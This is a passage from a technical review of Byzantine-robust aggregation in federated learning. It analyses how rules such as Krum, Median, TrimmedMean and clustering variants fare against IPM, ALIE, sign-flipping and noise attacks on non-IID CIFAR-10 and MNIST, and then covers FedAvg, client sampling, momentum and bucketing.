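On non-IID CIFAR-10, accuracy under every attack setting except label flipping was:

| Rule | IPM, ε = 0.5 | ALIE | SF | IPM, ε = 100 | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 79.44 | 10.00 | 26.48 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
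| Krum | 10.00 | 10.00 | 17.54 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| GeoMed | 10.00 | 10.00 | 18.98 | 16.21 | 10.00 |
| AutoGM | 10.00 | 10.00 | 18.44 | 10.00 | 18.97 |
| Median | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.08 |
| TrimmedMean | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| CC | 80.23 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Clustering | 77.47 | 10.00 | 24.77 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| ClippedClustering | 69.53 | 16.84 | 52.37 | 20.06 | 20.28 |

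On non-IID MNIST, it was:

| Rule | IPM, ε = 0.5 | ALIE | SF | IPM, ε = 100 | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 95.35 | 96.14 | 18.18 | 11.35 | 9.80 |
| Krum | 52.28 | 93.82 | 66.37 | 81.54 | 81.54 |
| GeoMed | 47.57 | 93.74 | 49.07 | 55.94 | 50.08 |
| AutoGM | 46.86 | 93.74 | 48.76 | 55.75 | 50.23 |
| Median | 15.62 | 92.90 | 52.39 | 19.52 | 79.96 |
| TrimmedMean | 21.52 | 92.53 | 76.85 | 12.60 | 89.43 |
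| CC | 95.35 | 96.14 | 82.70 | 11.35 | 9.58 |
| Clustering | 95.31 | 95.88 | 9.74 | 11.35 | 10.32 |
| ClippedClustering | 85.19 | 95.56 | 88.71 | 84.82 | 10.07 |

Only five of the 45 results on CIFAR-10 are above 50%, compared with 21 for the same rules and attacks on IID data. Four of the five come from the small version of IPM, which barely harms Mean either. TrimmedMean fell from 80.98% in the clean run to 10.00% under every attack, including label flipping.

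Part of the damage could come from missing data, because Byzantine clients don't contribute honest updates from their own images. The results for Mean suggest that this effect is small. Under IPM with ε = 0.5, Mean returns 0.625·h, where h is the average of the 15 honest updates, so the model learns nothing from the attackers' images. Mean still came within two points of its accuracy without an attack on both datasets.

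### Why small IPM attacks defeat Median and TrimmedMean

In the earlier example with one class per client, the two cat clients send 0.9 for the weight from the cat feature to the cat score. The others now send small random values around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Without attackers, Mean returns about 0.09 and Median about 0.003. Median's value is far too small but has the right sign, so the model can still learn slowly.

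If five of the clients without cats attack with ε = 0.5, each sends −0.06, because the honest average is 0.12. This is below nearly all the honest values, so the middle of the sorted list moves down into the lower half of the small random values. Median returns about −0.006, and TrimmedMean with an assumed M of 5 returns about −0.007. Both now push the weight slightly in the wrong direction, while Mean returns 0.075.

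With ε = 100 the attackers would send −12, but the order of the values would not change, so Median and TrimmedMean would give the same outputs. This may be why the strength of the attack mattered so little on non-IID MNIST, where Median scored 15.62% at ε = 0.5 and 19.52% at ε = 100. On IID MNIST, Median stayed near 90% at both strengths.

### Large attacks and sign flipping

On MNIST, Krum, GeoMed and AutoGM were about as accurate under IPM with ε = 100 as they were without attackers. They still rejected distant vectors well, but their accuracy without attackers was already lower than on IID data. Krum scored exactly 81.54% under both IPM with ε = 100 and Noise, probably because it never picked an attacker's update in either run and so made the same choices from the same honest updates.

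SF damaged Mean much more on non-IID data than on IID data. On MNIST, Mean's accuracy under SF was 95.19% with IID clients and 18.18% with non-IID clients. On IID data, the flipped gradients only shorten the average step, because every client holds every class. Under a Dirichlet split with alpha = 0.1, five of the 20 clients hold, on average, more than half the images of about two of the ten classes. If those five are the attackers, they can outweigh the honest clients on those classes and push the model away from the right answers.

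Losing two digits would lower the score by only about 20 points. The remaining loss may come from feedback, with honest gradients shrinking as the model fits the honest clients' images and the attackers' gradients growing as it gets worse on theirs. The MNIST scores fit this explanation, since the two rules that limit update length did best (ClippedClustering with 88.71% and CC with 82.70%). On CIFAR-10, however, CC scored 10.00%, below Mean's 26.48%.

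### ClippedClustering on non-IID data

ClippedClustering, the strongest rule on IID CIFAR-10, also has the highest accuracy in four of the five non-IID CIFAR-10 columns, but in three of those four its accuracy is only about 20% or less. Under IPM, its accuracy is 69.53% with ε = 0.5 and 20.06% with ε = 100, even though it shortens long updates.

The rule discards the smaller group, so it can remove a single honest client and keep the attackers if that client's update points further away from the rest than the attackers' vectors do. This is more likely when clients hold different classes. It could also happen under Noise, because random vectors are nearly at right angles to the honest updates, and an honest client's update can point more than 90 degrees away from the others.

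Clipping may then be too weak to prevent the attack. Suppose the larger group contains 14 honest clients and five attackers, and each honest update has length τ, the clipping threshold. If each honest update has a cosine similarity of 0.25 with the honest average h, then h has length 0.25τ and the honest updates sum to 14 × 0.25τ = 3.5τ. With ε = 100, each attacker's vector still has length τ after clipping, so the five sum to 5τ in the opposite direction and reverse the step. With ε = 0.5, each attacker's vector is half as long as h, or 0.125τ, and the five sum to about 0.6τ.

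Li and colleagues tailored an attack to this rule. With only three of the 20 clients Byzantine (15%), the attack made training diverge on non-IID data but did little harm on IID data.

One of these diverging runs was the MNIST run whose accuracy stayed at 92% while its loss rose to the plotting cap of 100,000 after 4,000 rounds. The true loss may have been higher. An image that the model classifies correctly adds at most ln 10, or about 2.3, to the cross-entropy loss, because the top-ranked of ten classes has a probability of at least 0.1. The 8% of images that the model got wrong must therefore account for nearly all the loss, averaging about 1.25 million each at the cap. The model gave the true classes of those images almost no probability. The main comparison reports only accuracy, so some of its runs with good scores could have similar damage.

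### What TrimmedMean's clean score leaves out

TrimmedMean does not appear to lower scores in a run without Byzantine clients, even on non-IID data, but its scores match Mean's so closely that the server probably trimmed nothing. Blades' *Source code for fedlib.aggregators.aggregators*, which the same research group released later, is consistent with this because its TrimmedMean removes as many values at each end as there are Byzantine clients. The study does not state the trimming setting it used.

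Actual trimming adds error even when every client is honest. Suppose that in one coordinate five of 20 honest clients send 1 and the other 15 send 0. Mean returns 0.25. With an assumed M of 5, TrimmedMean discards all five 1s and returns 0, so its squared error is a third of the variance of the updates, which is the worst case for TrimmedMean in a clean run.

Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, show that no rule able to withstand five attackers among 20 clients can have a smaller worst-case error, even when every client is honest. The general bound is

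κ ≥ (assumed M) / (K − M − assumed M)

which rises with the assumed M when the true M stays the same. They also list the clean worst cases from Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*. With 20 clients, these are 1/3 for TrimmedMean with an assumed M of 5, 9/11 for Median and 1 for GeoMed.

Median and GeoMed have no such setting, so their poor clean scores do measure the accuracy lost by using them. For TrimmedMean, the closest test of this in the study is the Noise attack on MNIST. The noise is larger than most honest values, so in each coordinate about three of the attackers' five values should lie above the honest ones and two below. If the assumed M was 5, the rule discarded those five and about five honest values, then averaged the other ten. TrimmedMean's accuracy under this attack was 89.43% on non-IID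 data, seven points below its clean score. On IID data, the attack lowered its accuracy by 3.5 points.

The CIFAR-10 results don't allow a similar estimate, because TrimmedMean scored only 16.33% under Noise even with IID clients. Its fall from 80.98% to 10.00% on CIFAR-10 combines the effects of the attack and of turning on trimming. Only a clean run with an assumed M of 5 could separate the two.

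### Why ALIE raised accuracy on MNIST

Four rules did much better on non-IID MNIST with ALIE attackers than with no attackers. Krum rose from 78.57% to 93.82%, GeoMed from 57.59% to 93.74%, AutoGM from 58.51% to 93.74% and Median from 80.10% to 92.90%.

These gains, like the smaller ones on IID data, probably occur because the rules return the attackers' vector, h + z·s, or something close to it. That vector draws on 15 clients' data instead of one client's, which matters more when the clients hold different classes.

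A rough calculation shows why Krum would pick it. Let V be the mean squared distance of the honest updates from h, and suppose that they are all equally far from one another. Two honest updates then lie at a squared distance of about 2V, and the attackers' vector lies at (1 + z²)·V from each honest update. With an assumed M of 5, Krum adds up the distances to 13 neighbours:

- For an attacker, four neighbours are exact copies at distance zero and nine are honest. The score is 9(1 + z²)·V.
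- For an honest client, five neighbours are attackers and eight are honest. The score is about 5(1 + z²)·V + 16V.

At z = 0.25 the scores are about 10V and 21V, and at z = 1 they are 18V and 26V. The attackers' vectors are selected in both cases. Mean also includes their vectors but dilutes the shift to a quarter of its size, which fits its slightly higher accuracy of 96.14%.

With five identical vectors among 20 equally spread ones, GeoMed returns exactly the attackers' vector if z is below about 0.35, and a point between that vector and h if z is larger. The scores of Krum, GeoMed and AutoGM under ALIE differ by at most 0.08 points here, so all three probably returned the same vector in nearly every round, as on IID MNIST. This suggests that the attack used the shift of 0.25 from the referee's formula rather than the full standard deviation in the sample code of the Blades paper. But so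 small a shift makes it harder to explain why even Mean collapsed under ALIE on CIFAR-10.

For Median, the five extra values near the honest average pull each coordinate's median towards that average. TrimmedMean lost four points instead of gaining, most likely because it trimmed nothing in its clean run and so had no loss to recover.

*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) found a similar effect with breast cancer data from six regions. ALIE with z = 1 raised Krum's score by 7.4 points on the concordance index, which measures how well a model ranks patients by survival. The other rules gained between 1.0 and 2.9 points. With one attacker among four or six clients, the usual formula gives z = 0, so the attacker sends the exact average and does no harm. Malkani excluded these runs from the averages over real attacks.

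These gains show that the attack was too weak on this task and that the rules performed poorly even without it, so they should not count as robustness. A better-tuned attack could give very different results. *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity* reports that ALIE and IPM become much more effective when calibrated to the variance of non-IID updates, and often do more damage than attacks designed for non-IID data.

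### One split and single runs

The study reports a single accuracy for each combination and describes a single severe split for each dataset, so the classes the attackers hold depend partly on chance. If the attackers control a random quarter of the clients, they would hold a majority of the images for no class in about 13% of splits with alpha = 0.1, and for three or more classes in about 27%. The results for SF could therefore be quite different with another split.

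If TrimmedMean trimmed nothing in the clean runs, it computed the same average as Mean, so the gap between them indicates how much results vary by chance. On CIFAR-10 the two differ by 0.29 points on IID data and 0.17 on non-IID data, possibly because rounding errors grew over thousands of rounds. Chance differences of this size cannot explain the drops of 46 to 69 points for Krum, GeoMed, AutoGM and Median. Karimireddy and colleagues' tests on MNIST, with a different split, also found large drops in clean runs for Krum, GeoMed and Median, so the result does not depend on one random split of the data.

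Accuracy is much less predictable when a rule is partly failing. For CIFAR-10 under ALIE, with 20% attackers and no momentum, the Blades paper by Li and colleagues reports an accuracy of 73.50% with a spread of 0.91 points for Mean, and 27.85% with a spread of 10.7 points for Median. Middling scores in the 2023 study, such as Krum's 52.28% on MNIST under the small version of IPM, may be just as uncertain.

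On CIFAR-10, CC scored 53.44% with no attackers and 80.23% under IPM with ε = 0.5, although that attack adds no useful information to the updates. The attack shortens the average step, which might have kept training stable. But a single bad run is a more likely explanation for the low score, because Mean trained stably with full-length steps when there were no attackers. The low score is therefore weak evidence that CC fails on non-IID data without attackers.

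The 2023 study tested no alpha between 0.1 and the IID case, so it cannot show how skewed the clients' data must be before the rules fail. The Blades paper varied alpha on CIFAR-10 under ALIE and found the attack much more effective on highly skewed splits such as alpha = 0.1. Results at alpha = 0.1 may therefore overstate the problem for clients whose data differ only moderately.

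## Why FedSGD and FedAvg give different results

Li and colleagues tested every combination of aggregation rule, attack and data split with both FedSGD and FedAvg, and conclude that robust rules withstand attacks better with FedAvg. The clearest case is the ALIE attack on IID CIFAR-10, where Mean's accuracy was 10.00% with FedSGD and 78.10% with FedAvg. On non-IID data, however, FedAvg can also lower accuracy. Without an attack, Mean's accuracy on non-IID CIFAR-10 was 81.15% with FedSGD and 63.35% with FedAvg.

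### Less noise, more drift

A FedAvg client that takes E local steps adds up E mini-batch gradients. While its local model stays close to the shared one, these gradients all have nearly the same expected value, ∇Fₖ, and their sampling errors partly cancel. Dividing the update by −ηE gives the average of these gradients, which has a sampling variance of about σ²/E. With 50 local steps, the typical sampling error is about a seventh of a single gradient's.

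Local steps do not reduce the heterogeneity, ζ², in the same way. They bring each client's update closer to its own ∇Fₖ, which still differs from the other clients' gradients. Suppose ∇F has length 1 and the honest updates deviate from it in unrelated directions. The cosine similarity of two honest updates is then about

1 / (1 + σ²/E + ζ²)

With σ² = 9, this gives:

| | One step | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
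| IID, ζ² = 0 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Non-IID, ζ² = 4 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Li and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between every pair of honest updates in runs without attacks. With FedSGD, the similarities varied widely on both IID and non-IID data, and many were negative. With FedAvg, the updates pointed in almost identical directions on IID data but were less similar on non-IID data.

They argue that when honest updates point in similar directions, the clustering rules can more easily group them together and exclude the attackers. But with FedAvg on IID CIFAR-10, Clustering still scored 10.00% under SF and under IPM with ε = 100, although both attacks send vectors that point away from the honest ones. The honest updates may not have stayed so similar throughout training.

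Over many local steps, a client's model moves from the shared model towards the optimum for its own data. Researchers call this client drift. Suppose two clients have the losses (w − 1)²/2 and 5(w + 1)²/2. The average loss is lowest at w = −2/3, and FedSGD with Mean stops there because the two gradients cancel. In FedAvg with 50 local steps and a learning rate of 0.1, each client almost reaches its own optimum, 1 or −1, in every round. Mean therefore puts the model near 0 each time, and further rounds do not correct the error. The average loss is 1.5 at 0, compared with 0.83 at −2/3.

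Drift probably explains much of Mean's 18-point loss on non-IID CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues describe such losses as a well-known drawback of FedAvg. Mean lost no accuracy on non-IID MNIST, an easier task, scoring 96.70% with FedSGD and 96.87% with FedAvg.

### FedAvg results on non-IID data

The table shows test accuracy in percent on non-IID CIFAR-10. All columns except the first are for FedAvg.

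| Rule | Clean, FedSGD | Clean | IPM, ε = 0.5 | ALIE | SF | IPM, ε = 100 | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 81.15 | 63.35 | 56.89 | 58.89 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Krum | 10.00 | 27.09 | 10.00 | 47.36 | 23.26 | 21.47 | 21.78 |
| GeoMed | 17.09 | 27.95 | 10.00 | 48.45 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 26.38 |
| AutoGM | 10.00 | 30.12 | 10.00 | 48.92 | 26.21 | 21.68 | 29.17 |
| Median | 10.00 | 57.62 | 20.60 | 49.49 | 48.60 | 16.96 | 42.58 |
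| TrimmedMean | 80.98 | 62.98 | 30.92 | 53.03 | 47.95 | 18.61 | 39.67 |
| CC | 53.44 | 63.39 | 56.97 | 59.29 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 17.24 |
| Clustering | 79.37 | 61.45 | 57.37 | 58.66 | 10.23 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| ClippedClustering | 76.83 | 62.52 | 53.31 | 56.51 | 24.31 | 31.24 | 48.55 |

FedAvg made complete failures less common. Under these five attacks, 13 of the 45 FedAvg accuracies were below 15%, compared with 30 for FedSGD. The biggest change was under ALIE, where no rule exceeded 17% with FedSGD and all nine scored between 47% and 60% with FedAvg.

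When a rule already worked with FedSGD, FedAvg usually reduced its accuracy. Under the small version of IPM, Mean's accuracy fell from 79.44% with FedSGD to 56.89% with FedAvg, and ClippedClustering's fell from 69.53% to 53.31%. Under SF, ClippedClustering's accuracy fell from 52.37% to 24.31%.

Median gained the most in the clean runs, rising from 10.00% to 57.62%, but the reason is unclear. With local steps, Median is still biased towards whatever most clients have in common, but the model learns more of that in each round because every update contains 50 steps of training.

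Krum's accuracy rose from 10.00% to 27.09%, but it may have done little more than return one client's local model. After 50 local steps, a client's update amounts to a model partly trained on that client's data, and a typical client in this split has a substantial share of only about three of the ten classes. A model that recognised three classes would score up to 30%. GeoMed and AutoGM scored about the same as Krum. All three rose to between 47% and 49% under ALIE, probably because they again returned the attackers' vector.

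On non-IID MNIST, the FedAvg results were:

| Rule | Clean | IPM, ε = 0.5 | ALIE | SF | IPM, ε = 100 | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 96.87 | 96.36 | 96.91 | 8.92 | 11.35 | 9.80 |
| Krum | 73.06 | 42.03 | 96.44 | 74.81 | 74.81 | 74.81 |
| GeoMed | 46.64 | 55.75 | 96.44 | 48.90 | 26.09 | 46.68 |
| AutoGM | 46.69 | 55.75 | 96.44 | 48.94 | 48.23 | 46.68 |
| Median | 89.85 | 58.06 | 96.14 | 86.97 | 32.16 | 92.43 |
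| TrimmedMean | 96.87 | 61.93 | 95.26 | 91.77 | 55.51 | 94.98 |
| CC | 96.88 | 96.35 | 96.91 | 9.74 | 11.35 | 9.80 |
| Clustering | 96.85 | 96.04 | 96.86 | 9.58 | 11.35 | 9.80 |
| ClippedClustering | 96.48 | 96.22 | 96.83 | 93.80 | 81.08 | 93.56 |

Median's clean accuracy improved here too, from 80.10% with FedSGD to 89.85% with FedAvg, but Krum, GeoMed and AutoGM were 5 to 12 points less accurate than with FedSGD. ClippedClustering's accuracy rose from 10.07% to 93.56% under Noise, and CC's fell from 82.70% to 9.74% under SF.

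### Why the two sets of runs are not directly comparable

Under FedAvg, each client computed five times as many gradients as under FedSGD (30,000 against 6,000), while attackers could send a tenth as many updates.

This matters for ALIE, whose shifts add up over the rounds. On IID data, the standard deviation of the honest weight changes is about √50 ≈ 7 times as large in a FedAvg round as in a FedSGD round at the same learning rate, so the attackers' shift is also about 7 times as large. Over the whole FedAvg run, the shifts add up to the equivalent of about 4,200 FedSGD rounds, compared with 6,000 in the FedSGD run, while each honest client takes five times as many steps as under FedSGD.

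Lower sampling noise alone does not explain the improvement, because under FedSGD, full batches of 2,500 images did not protect most rules from ALIE. A FedAvg client processes 50 × 64 = 3,200 images per round, including some repeats, so its update should be about as noisy, relative to its length, as the full-batch gradient. The longer training or some other effect of local steps must account for part of the improvement.

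SF is also a different attack under the two algorithms. A FedAvg attacker reverses the gradient at every local step, so its model gets worse for 50 steps. For example, if the loss is w²/2, the model starts at w = 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, an honest client's update after 50 steps is about −1, but an attacker's is about +116. If five of the 20 clients are attackers, Mean moves the model from 1 to about 29. With one step per round, as in FedSGD, Mean would move it to 0.95.

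A neural network's gradients usually grow less regularly than this, but the results fit the same pattern. On IID MNIST under SF, Mean scored 95.19% with FedSGD and 11.35% with FedAvg. CC and Clustering also collapsed with FedAvg, while Krum, which discards distant vectors, scored over 95% with both algorithms.

The comparison would be closer if the attacker trained normally and reversed only the finished update, which is how *PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) defines SF. In its experiments on IID CIFAR-10, Mean scored 66.67% with one local step and 73.36% with ten, so local steps do not by themselves make Mean more vulnerable to SF.

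Noise also differs in strength between the two algorithms. In FedSGD, the server multiplies it by the learning rate, which is at most 0.1, while in FedAvg it enters the weights at full strength throughout training. IPM and ALIE are easier to compare across the algorithms because their vectors scale with the honest updates.

### Local steps and momentum in a second study

Ergisi and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, three of them Byzantine. They varied the number of local steps and whether clients sent momentum. The runs with one local step lasted 2,000 rounds and those with ten lasted 1,000, so the ten-step runs again used five times as much computation.

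The experiments combine each existing robust rule with neighbour mixing, which averages each update with its nearest neighbours before aggregation. The ALIE and IPM attacks are tuned to move the aggregate as far as possible from the honest average. The table shows each rule's lowest accuracy across the clean run and five attack settings. The non-IID split has alpha = 0.1.

| Data, local steps | Mean | Median | TrimmedMean | GeoMed | Krum | CC | PRODIGY |
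|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID, 1 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 67.75 |
| IID, 10 | 10.00 | 57.80 | 57.65 | 57.45 | 54.34 | 57.80 | 83.44 |
| IID, 1, momentum | 10.00 | 51.91 | 51.35 | 51.41 | 48.47 | 10.00 | 71.39 |
| IID, 10, momentum | 10.00 | 80.57 | 80.56 | 80.75 | 79.89 | 37.79 | 80.10 |
| Non-IID, 1 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 9.85 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 9.97 | 45.24 |
| Non-IID, 10 | 10.00 | 11.69 | 10.33 | 20.97 | 14.06 | 23.74 | 61.46 |
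| Non-IID, 1, momentum | 10.00 | 10.26 | 10.02 | 9.97 | 10.02 | 9.96 | 38.62 |
| Non-IID, 10, momentum | 10.00 | 15.89 | 11.27 | 12.07 | 18.77 | 25.45 | 46.65 |

On IID data, local steps and momentum each helped, and together they raised the accuracy of Median, TrimmedMean, GeoMed and Krum to about 80% even under the worst attack. On non-IID data, the same combination left these rules below 20%, and ALIE was the worst attack for all four. Ergisi and colleagues conclude that neither local steps nor momentum consistently improves robustness on non-IID data.

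The individual results for local steps look better than this conclusion suggests. On non-IID data, using ten local steps instead of one did not lower accuracy for any combination of rule and attack, and often raised it. Under IPM with ε = 0.1 and no momentum, TrimmedMean's accuracy rose from 9.85% to 53.46%. But its clean accuracy also rose, from 60.43% to 77.01%, so at least part of the gain probably came from the extra training. Under SF, TrimmedMean's accuracy was about 6 points below its clean accuracy with one local step and about 8 points below with ten.

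Momentum had more mixed effects on non-IID data. With ten local steps under SF, it lowered Krum's accuracy from 67.84% to 39.56% but raised Mean's from 10.00% to 63.96%, the highest of any rule with momentum in that setting.

The clean accuracy of mean aggregation on non-IID data changed in opposite directions in the two studies. In Ergisi and colleagues' runs without momentum, it rose from 59.34% with one local step to 75.25% with ten. In the 2023 study, it fell from 81.15% to 63.35% with 50 local steps. Ergisi and colleagues' one-step runs were probably undertrained because they had only 2,000 gradient steps, and ten local steps allow less drift than 50.

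PRODIGY, the rule Ergisi and colleagues propose, was the only one they tested that withstood ALIE on non-IID data. It gives a client more weight if its update lies near the others, but less if its closest neighbours are nearly identical to it. The three attackers in an ALIE or IPM attack send exactly the same vector, so PRODIGY gives them a weight of zero. Attackers who varied their vectors would be a harder test, and Ergisi and colleagues leave optimal collusion to future work.

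### What theory predicts for local steps

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, analysed FedAvg with a robust rule in place of Mean. Their bound on the average squared length of the gradient during training includes a Byzantine term that does not shrink with more rounds:

165κ·(σ²/E + 6ζ²)

κ is the aggregation rule's robustness coefficient. More local steps reduce the part of the bound due to sampling variance, but not the part due to heterogeneity. Data and Diggavi's earlier bound (2021) grew in proportion to E.

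The bound also includes two terms for drift:

(10/3)·η²L²·(E − 1)·σ² + (40/3)·η²L²·E(E − 1)·ζ²

where L limits how quickly the gradient can change as the weights change. Both terms are zero for one local step. At a fixed learning rate, the second grows roughly with the square of E. The theorem therefore requires a small learning rate. If the server applies the aggregated change in full, as in the 2023 study, ηL can be at most 1/(36E). The second drift term is then at most about 0.01·ζ².

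The 2023 study used an initial learning rate of 0.1 for both algorithms. At that rate, with 50 local steps, the theorem applies only if L is at most about 0.006, which is unrealistically small for a typical neural network. The theorem's prediction that local steps reduce the damage from attackers therefore does not apply to those runs.

Allouah and colleagues tested their prediction with 150 clients. They varied the number of local steps, E, from 5 to 35 and set the learning rate proportional to 1/E, which keeps the distance a client moves in each round roughly constant. More local steps improved accuracy against the stronger attacks, with 15 attackers on IID CIFAR-10 and with 30 attackers on handwritten characters from different writers. The runs with more steps still used more computation.

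### When the server samples only some clients

FedAvg normally uses a random sample of clients in each round, which Li and colleagues avoided. With 20 clients, five of them Byzantine, the chance that at least half of a sample is Byzantine depends on the sample size:

| Clients sampled | Chance in one round |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 5 | 7.3% |
| 10 | 1.6% |
| 11 or more | 0 |

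These figures come from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, use it to show how the risk accumulates. If the chance in one round is P and the rounds are independent, the chance of at least one such round in T rounds is

1 − (1 − P)^T

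When ten clients are sampled per round, the probability that half of them are Byzantine in at least one round is about 81% after 100 rounds. A run of 600 rounds would include about ten such rounds.

Maric and Abbas point out that such a round removes the rule's guarantee but does not necessarily ruin the model. The outcome depends on what the attackers send. In the worst case, one such round can destroy the training, according to *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (2023). The paper proposes clipping the differences between successive gradients to limit the damage.

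Attackers can also choose when to take part. If the five attackers are always available but each of the 15 honest clients is available 30% of the time, a round has on average 4.5 honest clients and five attackers.

Some experiments leave out the risk that a random sample contains more attackers than the aggregation rule tolerates. In *SLSGD*, which they describe as the first study of robustness with local steps, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) sampled ten of 100 clients per round but fixed the number of attackers in each sample at two or four. Their version of TrimmedMean tolerates at most four attackers among ten clients. If 20 of the 100 clients had been Byzantine and the server had sampled at random, about 2.5% of the rounds would have included five or more attackers.

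Allouah and colleagues derive a sample size that, with a chosen probability, keeps the number of attackers within the assumed M in every round. For 150 clients, 15 of them Byzantine, and 500 rounds, sampling 26 clients per round is enough for a probability of 99%. But the server must then set M to 11, or 42% of the sample, although only 10% of all clients are Byzantine. TrimmedMean would discard 22 of the 26 values in each coordinate and average the other four. On non-IID data, this could exclude many honest clients' contributions.

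They also varied the number of clients sampled per round, with 30 attackers among 150 clients. Training failed when the server sampled fewer than about 30 clients. Whenever a sample contained too many attackers, they set all the model's weights to zero, so the result shows how often this happened, not how much damage a particular attack would do.

*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2025) argues that these sample sizes require too much communication, and that the method remains vulnerable to ALIE because clients do not send momentum. Allouah and colleagues had considered momentum impractical because the server may select each client only a few times. In the paper's own method, the server stores every client's latest momentum and aggregates the stored values together with the new ones. The aggregation rule then always receives a vector for every client, so the attackers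 remain a minority even when they make up most of the sample.

If the server samples 10% of the clients in each round, an unsampled client's latest gradient is ten rounds old on average. The method relies on small steps to keep such old gradients useful. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 20% Byzantine clients and 10% participation, it was the most accurate of the methods compared. Each sampled client computed only one gradient per round, so the test does not cover the drift that local steps cause.

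## Repairs for non-IID data and the limit on them, 2021–2026

Most repairs keep the aggregation rule and change its inputs. The errors of Krum, Median and GeoMed grow with the spread of the honest updates, so making those updates more alike before aggregation should reduce the errors. Client momentum averages each client's gradients over time. Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing average the updates of different clients within one round.

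### What a repaired rule should guarantee

In *Learning from History*, Karimireddy and colleagues set a stricter standard than a finite robustness coefficient κ. Let ρ² bound the expected squared distance between any two honest updates. A rule is a robust aggregator if, for every Byzantine fraction up to some limit below one half,

E‖AGG(Δ₁, …, Δ_K) − honest average‖² ≤ c·(M/K)·ρ²

where c is a constant that does not depend on the data or the number of clients. They also prove that no rule can guarantee an error of a smaller order than (M/K)·ρ².

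When M is zero, the right-hand side is zero, so the rule must return the exact average of the updates, however much they differ. Krum, Median and GeoMed fail this requirement for any value of c. In the earlier example with 21 honest clients, all three return +1 although the average is 0.05. The definition based on κ allows this error because κ only has to be finite, even when there are no attackers.

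In their later paper on heterogeneous datasets, Karimireddy and colleagues added a condition to the 2021 definition: the rule may use M/K but not the honest spread ρ². The spread changes during training, so a rule that depends on it would have to be retuned as training proceeds. Centered clipping (CC) satisfies the 2021 definition but not this condition, because its radius should match the spread. They describe designing a version of CC that sets its radius automatically as an important open question.

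### Client momentum

Client momentum answers a result from *Learning from History*: attackers can mislead any rule without memory by repeating a small push that looks like sampling noise. A round of FedSGD with client momentum goes as follows:

1. The server sends the model w to every client.
2. Client k computes a mini-batch gradient gₖ and updates a stored vector, mₖ ← β·mₖ + (1 − β)·gₖ, which starts at zero.
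3. The client sends mₖ instead of gₖ.
4. The server takes the step w ← w − η·AGG(m₁, …, m_K).

The stored vector is a weighted average of the client's past gradients, with most of the weight on roughly the last 1/(1 − β) of them. Sampling errors from different rounds are independent and partly cancel. In the long run, their variance in mₖ is

σ²·(1 − β)/(1 + β)

With β = 0.9, the variance is σ²/19, so the typical sampling error falls to less than a quarter of its former size. On IID data, the shift in an ALIE attack shrinks by the same factor, because the attackers set it as a multiple of the honest workers' standard deviation. A push that stays the same from round to round does not average out, so it stands out more against the reduced noise.

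Memory also lets the server tell whether rare, very large gradients come from honest clients or from attackers, which it cannot do in the 2021 proof. Over many rounds, every client sends such gradients if they are honest, but the same M clients always send them if they are an attack. This works only if the same clients stay Byzantine. Karimireddy and colleagues note that if attackers could control different clients in each round, the lower bound would apply to every algorithm. They suggest registering all clients in advance to prevent attackers from changing identity.

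With a robust aggregator and IID data, they prove that the average squared gradient after T rounds is at most of the order of

√(σ²/T · (1/K + M/K))

which goes to zero as training continues. With 20 clients and five attackers, the bracket is 0.30, compared with 0.05 without attackers. Leaving out constants, the server needs about six times as many rounds to reach the same bound. β must also move closer to 1 as T grows. In their tests on IID CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, momentum generally helped every rule, especially against ALIE and IPM.

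On non-IID data, momentum removes only part of the spread. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) introduced nearest-neighbour mixing and tested it together with client momentum. *Fixing by Mixing* includes a bound on the mean squared distance of the honest momentum vectors from their average:

3·(1 − β)/(1 + β)·(1 + 1/(K − M))·σ² + 3ζ²

The first term shrinks as β approaches 1, but the heterogeneity term does not change. In the earlier example with σ² = 1 and ζ² = 9, an ALIE attacker with z = 0.25 could shift a coordinate by 0.79. With β = 0.9 and slowly changing full gradients, the attacker can still shift it by 0.75. Momentum also does not help Median in the example with one class per client, because a cat client's past gradients all come from cats and the other 18 clients still send zero for the cat weight.

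### Bucketing

Bucketing mixes the clients' data by averaging updates in small random groups:

1. The server shuffles the K updates.
2. It divides them into buckets of s updates each. The last bucket may be smaller.
3. It averages the updates in each bucket.
4. It applies the aggregation rule to the bucket averages.

The server draws new buckets every round, so a client with unusual data shares a bucket with different clients each time. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the expected squared distance between two buckets of honest updates is at most ρ²/s, and that each bucket's expected value is still the honest average.

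The disadvantage is that one Byzantine update can spoil a whole bucket. M attackers can spoil up to M of the roughly K/s buckets, so the Byzantine share can grow by a factor of s. The default setting of the 2023 comparison has 20 clients and five attackers. Even with pairs (s = 2), the attackers land in five different buckets in about 52% of rounds. Half of the ten inputs to the rule are then bad, and no rule has a guarantee in that case.

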